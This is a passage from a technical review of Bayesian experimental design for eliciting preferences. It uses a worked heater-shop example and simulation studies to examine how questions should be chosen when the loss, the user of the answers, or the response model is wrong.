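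Other worst-case methods protect against different errors. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* guards against a simulator that misrepresents how the data arise. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes a method that takes the worst case over families of priors and noise levels. The review notes that statisticians have studied the sensitivity of Bayesian answers for decades but have studied the sensitivity of Bayesian designs much less.

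### A wider menu

The designer might instead put every item the user could plausibly want on one menu. Ellis and colleagues' choice of a target domain has a similar effect, because a broad domain makes more differences between rewards matter.

Adding items can also stop the assistant from learning about a need. Suppose the designer adds heater C, which has a cut-off and is worth 10 to everybody. No answer about safety could improve on buying C, so the safety question is worth nothing and the assistant does not ask it. If C turns out to be sold out, the assistant must choose between A and B without the answer, and loses 1.2 on average. A single wide menu treats every item as certain to be available, so one excellent item can make every question appear worthless. Using several possible menus, each with a probability, avoids this. If C has a 30% chance of being sold out, the safety question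 keeps 30% of its value, or 0.36.

### Keeping some questions for information

Another safeguard is to reserve a share of the questions, perhaps one in five, for whatever the assumed loss ignores. In the shop, an assistant with two questions would ask about safety and then about colour. The colour question is wasted if the old menu was right, but the assistant gains 5 if the coloured item comes up. If each question aimed at the decision adds less than the one before, the reserve replaces only the least valuable ones. A reserve also avoids converting bits into units of payoff, which a score that adds the two together would require.

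Raw information gain is a poor rule for using the reserve, because questions about a finely described feature, such as the shade of colour, could use it all up before the assistant learned whether the user minds noise. It would be better to ask one question about each neglected feature. The system also has to keep the answers in a form it can use later. In the test with hidden sources, Rossa and colleagues fed measurements chosen for squared error to the action network trained for the logarithmic loss. The squared error rose about 300-fold, so if the loss changes, the designer should retrain the action network or compute the decision afresh.

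The designer can use the 2ε bound to get some of this protection without setting questions aside. If a question scores more than 2ε below the best under the assumed loss, it really is worse, and the designer can drop it. The designer cannot reliably tell from the assumed loss which of the remaining questions is better, so may as well pick the most informative. The chosen question is then at most 4ε worse than the true best. This works well when many questions are nearly equal, as in Go and colleagues' drug model, where the later samples allowed a lower dose and were about as informative as the one at hour 17.

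None of these experiments tested a reserve. The closest evidence comes from the pendulum experiments with the logarithmic loss, which keeps rewarding precision about every unknown. Queries trained for that loss had a squared error of 7.2 on the single pendulum, level with DAD, and 1.31 on the double pendulum, well below DAD's 2.10. A designer who is unsure of the loss might therefore do well to assume one that covers every unknown. In the heater shop, this would have helped only if the designer had included colour among the unknowns to be estimated.

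## When someone else uses the answers, or the model of the person is wrong

Both criteria assume that whoever asks the questions also acts on the answers and chooses the best action available. They also assume that the response model is correct. In practice, a company may publish its comparisons for others to use, a regulator may judge a trial by its own test, and people may answer more carelessly than the model predicts.

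### A salesman with a different threshold

In the heater shop, the assistant switches from heater A to heater B when the probability of a safety need exceeds 0.4. Suppose it instead passes the answers to a cautious salesman, who sells B when that probability exceeds 0.3. Without a question, the probability is 0.2, so both would choose A. The table shows how the value of one safety question depends on how often users answer it correctly.

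| Correct answers | Value if the assistant chooses | Value if the salesman chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.12 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 1.20 |

When the answer is 70% accurate, a warning raises the probability of a need to 0.37. The salesman then sells B, worth 6, although A would be worth 6.32 on average. This happens 38% of the time and lowers the average payoff by 0.12. When the answer is 60% accurate, a warning is too weak to change the sale. This salesman's customers are therefore better off with the 60% answer, even though it is equivalent to the 70% answer with noise added and nobody who acted optimally would prefer it.

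Iqbal and Rainforth split the expected loss under somebody else's rule, which they call the usage risk, into two parts:

$$R(q) = \text{BR}(q) + C(q).$$

The first part is the Bayes risk. The second, the incompatibility cost, is the extra loss that comes from having the rule choose the action. If we measure loss as regret, the 70% question has a Bayes risk of 1.2 and an incompatibility cost of 0.12. When the action is an estimate and the loss is squared error, the incompatibility cost is the average squared distance between the rule's estimate and the posterior mean.

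An experimenter who ignores the rule and minimises the Bayes risk loses at most the incompatibility cost of the design they pick, and may lose much less. For example, if the rule is equally bad after every question, it does not affect which question is best.

### When more information can hurt

The function *r*(*p*) gives the expected loss from following the rule at belief *p*. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more informative data never increase the usage risk if and only if *r* is concave. They assume that θ has finitely many values, that the prior gives each a positive probability, and that the rule depends on the data only through the posterior.

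If *r* is concave, an answer cannot raise the loss on average, for the same reason that it cannot raise a concave measure of uncertainty. If *r* is not concave, some pair of beliefs has a higher average loss than a blend of the two. A question that separates those beliefs then does worse than a blurred version that merges them.

For the cautious salesman,

$$r(p) = \begin{cases} 6p & \text{if } p \le 0.3 \\ 4(1-p) & \text{if } p > 0.3. \end{cases}$$

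At 0.3 this jumps from 1.8 to 2.8, which a concave function cannot do. At the assistant's own threshold of 0.4, the two lines meet, so there is no jump. Every valid measure of uncertainty counts information as harmless, so none, including Shannon's, can always rank questions correctly for this salesman's customers.

Not knowing who will act can help. Suppose the user might meet any of many salesmen, whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At belief *p*, a share *p* of them sell B and the rest sell A, so the average loss is

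$$(1-p)\,6p + p\,4(1-p) = 10\,p(1-p).$$

This is concave, and the 70% question is now worth about 0.17 on average. Some salesmen still misuse the answer, but the others gain more from it.

More information can also hurt people who choose well but revise their beliefs badly. According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), when there are more than two possible states, only two continuous ways of revising beliefs guarantee that more information never hurts in any decision: Bayes' rule and never changing one's mind.

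### Persuading a sceptical consumer

Iqbal and Rainforth simulated a manufacturer who inspects a batch of goods before a consumer accepts or refuses it. The batch has 16 zones, with defects clustered around one of them. Each inspection destroys eight units from one zone, and the manufacturer can make at most 30 inspections.

The manufacturer believes that 60% of lots are good and has no view on where the defects are. The consumer believes that 40% are good, suspects defects in four particular zones, and accepts a lot only if they are at least 80% sure that it is good. The manufacturer loses 1 if the consumer decides wrongly and 0.004 for each inspection.

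| What the inspections aimed at | Number of inspections | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer's decision | Up to 30 | 0.265 |
| The manufacturer's own decision | 30 | 0.414 |
| Information about the lot | 30 | 0.432 |
| Nothing (random) | 30 | 0.524 |
| The manufacturer's own decision | Up to 30 | 0.648 |

When inspections were chosen for the consumer's decision, 96% of the first five went to the four suspected zones, compared with 15% when they were chosen for the manufacturer's own decision.

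The last row is worse than not inspecting, because without evidence the consumer would refuse every lot, at an average loss of only 0.6. The manufacturer in that row stopped inspecting as soon as they had made their own decision, usually before the fifteenth inspection, and the consumer accepted fewer than 1% of the lots. With all 30 inspections, choosing them for the manufacturer's own decision did about as well as choosing them for information (the difference is within the variation between training runs), so the main weakness of the decision-based approach was its stopping rule.

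The consumer sees every result here, so the manufacturer does not deceive them. A consumer who acts optimally on their own beliefs cannot expect to lose from seeing the data. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that this guarantee fails if the manufacturer reports only some results and the consumer takes the report at face value.

### Cautious buyers, regulators and fixed classifiers

In another simulation, an experimenter divides 24 noisy measurements among 16 candidates, such as drug compounds. Someone else then picks a candidate or keeps the current option. This person considers a candidate only if its estimated advantage is more than κ standard deviations above zero. At κ = 0 they choose as the experimenter would, and at κ = 3 they need to be more than 99.8% sure that a candidate is an improvement.

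Caution makes repeated measurement more valuable, because each repeat lowers the estimated advantage a candidate needs. With the noise in this simulation and κ = 3, that advantage is 1.8 after one measurement, about 1.05 after four and about 0.73 after nine. The ordinary knowledge gradient does not account for this requirement, and its losses rose quickly with κ. A version based on the cautious person's decision had a slightly higher Bayes risk but cut the incompatibility cost by two thirds. Choosing measurements for information did worse here than both, even though the ordinary knowledge gradient models the wrong person's decision.

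A regulator's rule can matter even more. In one drug-trial simulation, the regulator applies a significance test, so running no trial means no approval and is worth nothing to the sponsor. The sponsor's prior already favours the treatment, so if the regulator shared the sponsor's beliefs and aims, running no trial would be the best plan. Immediate approval would be worth 87.5 million euros, compared with 75.5 million for the best single-stage trial. Trials that Iqbal and Rainforth designed for the significance test were worth about 57.8 million. Designing for the wrong one of two possible tests cost only about 0.2 million, so the sponsor needed only a rough idea of how the regulator would decide.

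Sometimes a rough idea of the rule is not enough. In a third test, a program divided a limited amount of measurement precision over the image of a handwritten digit, which one of two fixed classifiers then had to identify. The classifiers differed only in which half of the digit their training images had shown most clearly, yet each did worse with measurements chosen for the other than with measurements chosen for itself. Each also did worse with measurements chosen for information about the digit. The version of the program that chose those measurements trained its own classifier on them, which was right 92.6 to 97.8% of the time, depending on the total precision, and beat both fixed classifiers at every level.

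### Preference data for a separate training procedure

Language model developers often pass their comparisons to a training procedure that doesn't compute a posterior or choose a Bayes act. DPO, for example, uses a fixed rule to turn labelled pairs into a policy. Iqbal and Rainforth did not test their method on preference data, so its consequences for DPO are inferred.

Their split of the loss holds for any rule, including DPO. A set of comparisons can therefore have a low Bayes risk but a high incompatibility cost, if an ideal learner could train a good policy from it but DPO cannot. This would fit Melikidze and colleagues' finding that pairs chosen for information gave slightly better reward models than random pairs but worse DPO models. The concavity theorem does not apply directly, because DPO learns from the responses themselves as well as from the preference information in the labels.

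If the inference is right, a developer should compare selection rules by running the procedure that will use the labels, perhaps on a smaller model. An organisation that publishes a dataset could average the results over the procedures its users are likely to run. Simulating thousands of training runs would take too much compute for a large language model, although Iqbal and Rainforth ran thousands of simulations with their rules, which need far less.

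### The wrong noise level

The response model can be wrong even when the same assistant asks the questions and acts on the answers. Suppose the assistant shows a user both heaters and asks which they would choose. B is worth 6 more than A to a user with a safety need, and A is worth 4 more than B to any other user. The assistant assumes β = 0.5, so it expects users with a safety need to pick the wrong heater 5% of the time and other users to do so 12% of the time. In fact β = 0.2, and the error rates are 23% and 31%.

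The assistant could instead ask the earlier question about a toddler, which everyone answers correctly and where a yes proves a need.

| Question | Information (bits) | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Which heater? (assumed β = 0.5) | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Which heater? (true β = 0.2) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Does a toddler live with you? | 0.27 | 0.60 |

With the assumed noise, both criteria favour asking about the heaters. With the true noise, both favour asking about the toddler.

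The assistant also misreads the answer. If the user picks B, the probability of a need under the assumed and true models is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.953}{0.2 \times 0.953 + 0.8 \times 0.119} = 0.67, \qquad \frac{0.2 \times 0.769}{0.2 \times 0.769 + 0.8 \times 0.310} = 0.38.$$

The assistant therefore buys B when A is slightly better. It expects the question to raise the payoff by 0.76, but the question lowers it by 0.07. The assistant also becomes more confident while its beliefs become less accurate. The average entropy of its belief falls from 0.72 to 0.43 bits, but its log loss, which depends on the probability it gives to the truth, rises from 0.72 to 0.78 bits. Average entropy and log loss would be equal if the response model were correct.

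*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that this danger is general. When the model or the inference is wrong, Blackwell's guarantee fails, and the design ranked most informative can amplify bias and produce confident errors. The paper defends one measure that penalises errors of inference and proposes another that penalises errors in the model. Iqbal and Rainforth treat this problem as a special case of the one they study, because an assistant with the wrong posterior in effect follows a fixed rule that is not the Bayes act.

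The opposite mistake reduces the gain by less here. An assistant that assumes β = 0.2 when β is actually 0.5 asks about the toddler and gains 0.60 instead of 0.76.

### The wrong shape

A response model can also be wrong about how preferences depend on the options. Suppose a user's dislike of a delay grows with the square of its length, but the assistant assumes the relationship is a straight line. For delays of up to an hour, the most informative way to learn that line is to ask for half the ratings at no delay and half at a full hour. The fitted line matches the user's dislike at both extremes but overestimates it for every delay in between. Even with unlimited ratings, its average squared error is six times that of the best straight line, which the assistant would find by asking about delays at random across the hour.

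In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in simulated preference learning. A program asked simulated people whether they would accept various gambles, each with a possible gain and a possible loss. It modeled them as weighing outcomes by their probabilities, as in expected utility theory. When this model was correct, choosing gambles for information gain made learning faster than choosing them at random. When the simulated people instead distorted probabilities and gave extra weight to losses, as in prospect theory, choosing for information gain led to systematically worse predictions.

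The harm shrank when the program assumed that choices were noisier than they really were. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues ran regression simulations in which they kept the questions chosen under the lower noise level and changed only the noise assumed in the analysis. The improvement was nearly the same, so it came mostly from less confident predictions rather than better questions.

Some papers study how to interpret behaviour but not how to choose questions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that small, adversarially chosen errors in a model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, which the paper argues are reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating every kind of irrationality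 as random noise impaired inference much more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they have not noticed a larger one further away. A program that assumes they saw both will conclude they prefer the small one.

### People whose preferences change

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, ran simulations of people whose preferences shift during the interview. When each option had few features, a program that chose questions for information recovered quickly from the shift and still beat random questions. With many features and a drastic shift, it did the same as or worse than random questions, because it chose questions based on outdated answers.

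Information-based questions kept their advantage when people made more errors on close choices than on easy ones, as in the logistic model. When people's underlying weights varied from one answer to the next, these questions kept their advantage only if the variation was small.

Real people sometimes change their answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Participants saw six of the comparisons repeatedly and gave a different answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, more often when the patients' advantages were closely balanced. Models trained on the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16% higher than models trained on stable participants.

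Some participants seemed to adopt a simpler rule, while others varied at random. Old answers should count for less when someone has adopted a new rule, but not when they vary at random. A model that assumes fixed preferences treats both cases as random variation. The study used random comparisons apart from the repeated ones, so it does not show how either criterion would have performed.

### Which criterion suffers more

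Overstall and McGree (2019) make the most direct comparison in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*. They choose a design using one model of how the data arise but plan to analyse the data with another. In one example, an experimenter has 16 runs to fit a curved surface with ten coefficients, but the true responses may not follow any such surface.

| Aim | Score of the usual design if the surface may be wrong | Score of the robust design if the surface is right |
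|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 7% | 85% |
| Low squared error | 10% | 84% |

The scores are percentages of the best achievable. The usual designs lost about as much on one aim as on the other, almost entirely because they had too few repeats. For both aims, the robust designs used only ten different settings and used the other six runs for repeats, which reveal the noise without relying on the surface. Because squared error counts every coefficient, this comparison does not show how well a design for a narrow decision would do. In a second example, about the speed of a chemical reaction, the usual squared-error design still scored 86%.

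Overstating the noise hurts one-step decision rules more. Suppose the assistant can only ask which heater the user prefers, and assumes that β = 0.2 when the truth is 0.5. Under that assumption, no single answer could change the purchase, so an assistant that looks only for immediate improvement stops at once. If an assistant that seeks information asks twice and the errors are independent, the payoff rises by 1.04, even though it interprets the answers with the wrong noise level. Overstated noise also made Wu and Gardner's exact rule perform slightly worse than EUBO in one test.

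When the model assumes the wrong shape for a person's preferences, choosing questions for the decision does not reliably help. Suppose the assistant only has to decide whether to accept a half-hour delay. Under its straight-line model, one rating at each end of the range predicts the dislike of that delay just as precisely as two ratings of the delay itself. If the assistant has little prior knowledge, a decision-based rule therefore ranks the two plans equally. But asking about the half-hour delay directly gives the right answer on average, while asking about the ends predicts twice the true dislike. The designer could break such ties in favour of questions that closely resemble the decision.

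None of these studies compares the two criteria when people follow prospect theory, behave short-sightedly or change their preferences. In simulations, Sloman and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues compared information-based questions only with random ones or with another uncertainty-based rule. A useful experiment would be to ask real people questions chosen by information gain, by decision value and at random, then compare the resulting decisions with the choices those people make weeks later.

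*Optimal experimental design* calls several remedies for a wrong model partial at best, because they require the designer to write a better one. Other remedies replace the ordinary posterior with a modified one, an approach that *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* criticises as ad hoc.

Repeating a question is a simple way to check the noise level. If users answered the question about the two heaters twice, with independent errors, their two answers would match about 81% of the time at β = 0.5 and 59% at β = 0.2. Forty repeats spread over many users would usually be enough to distinguish the two values. An assistant that treats β as known would never repeat a question for this purpose under either criterion, so the designer has to reserve some questions for repeats or include β among the unknowns.
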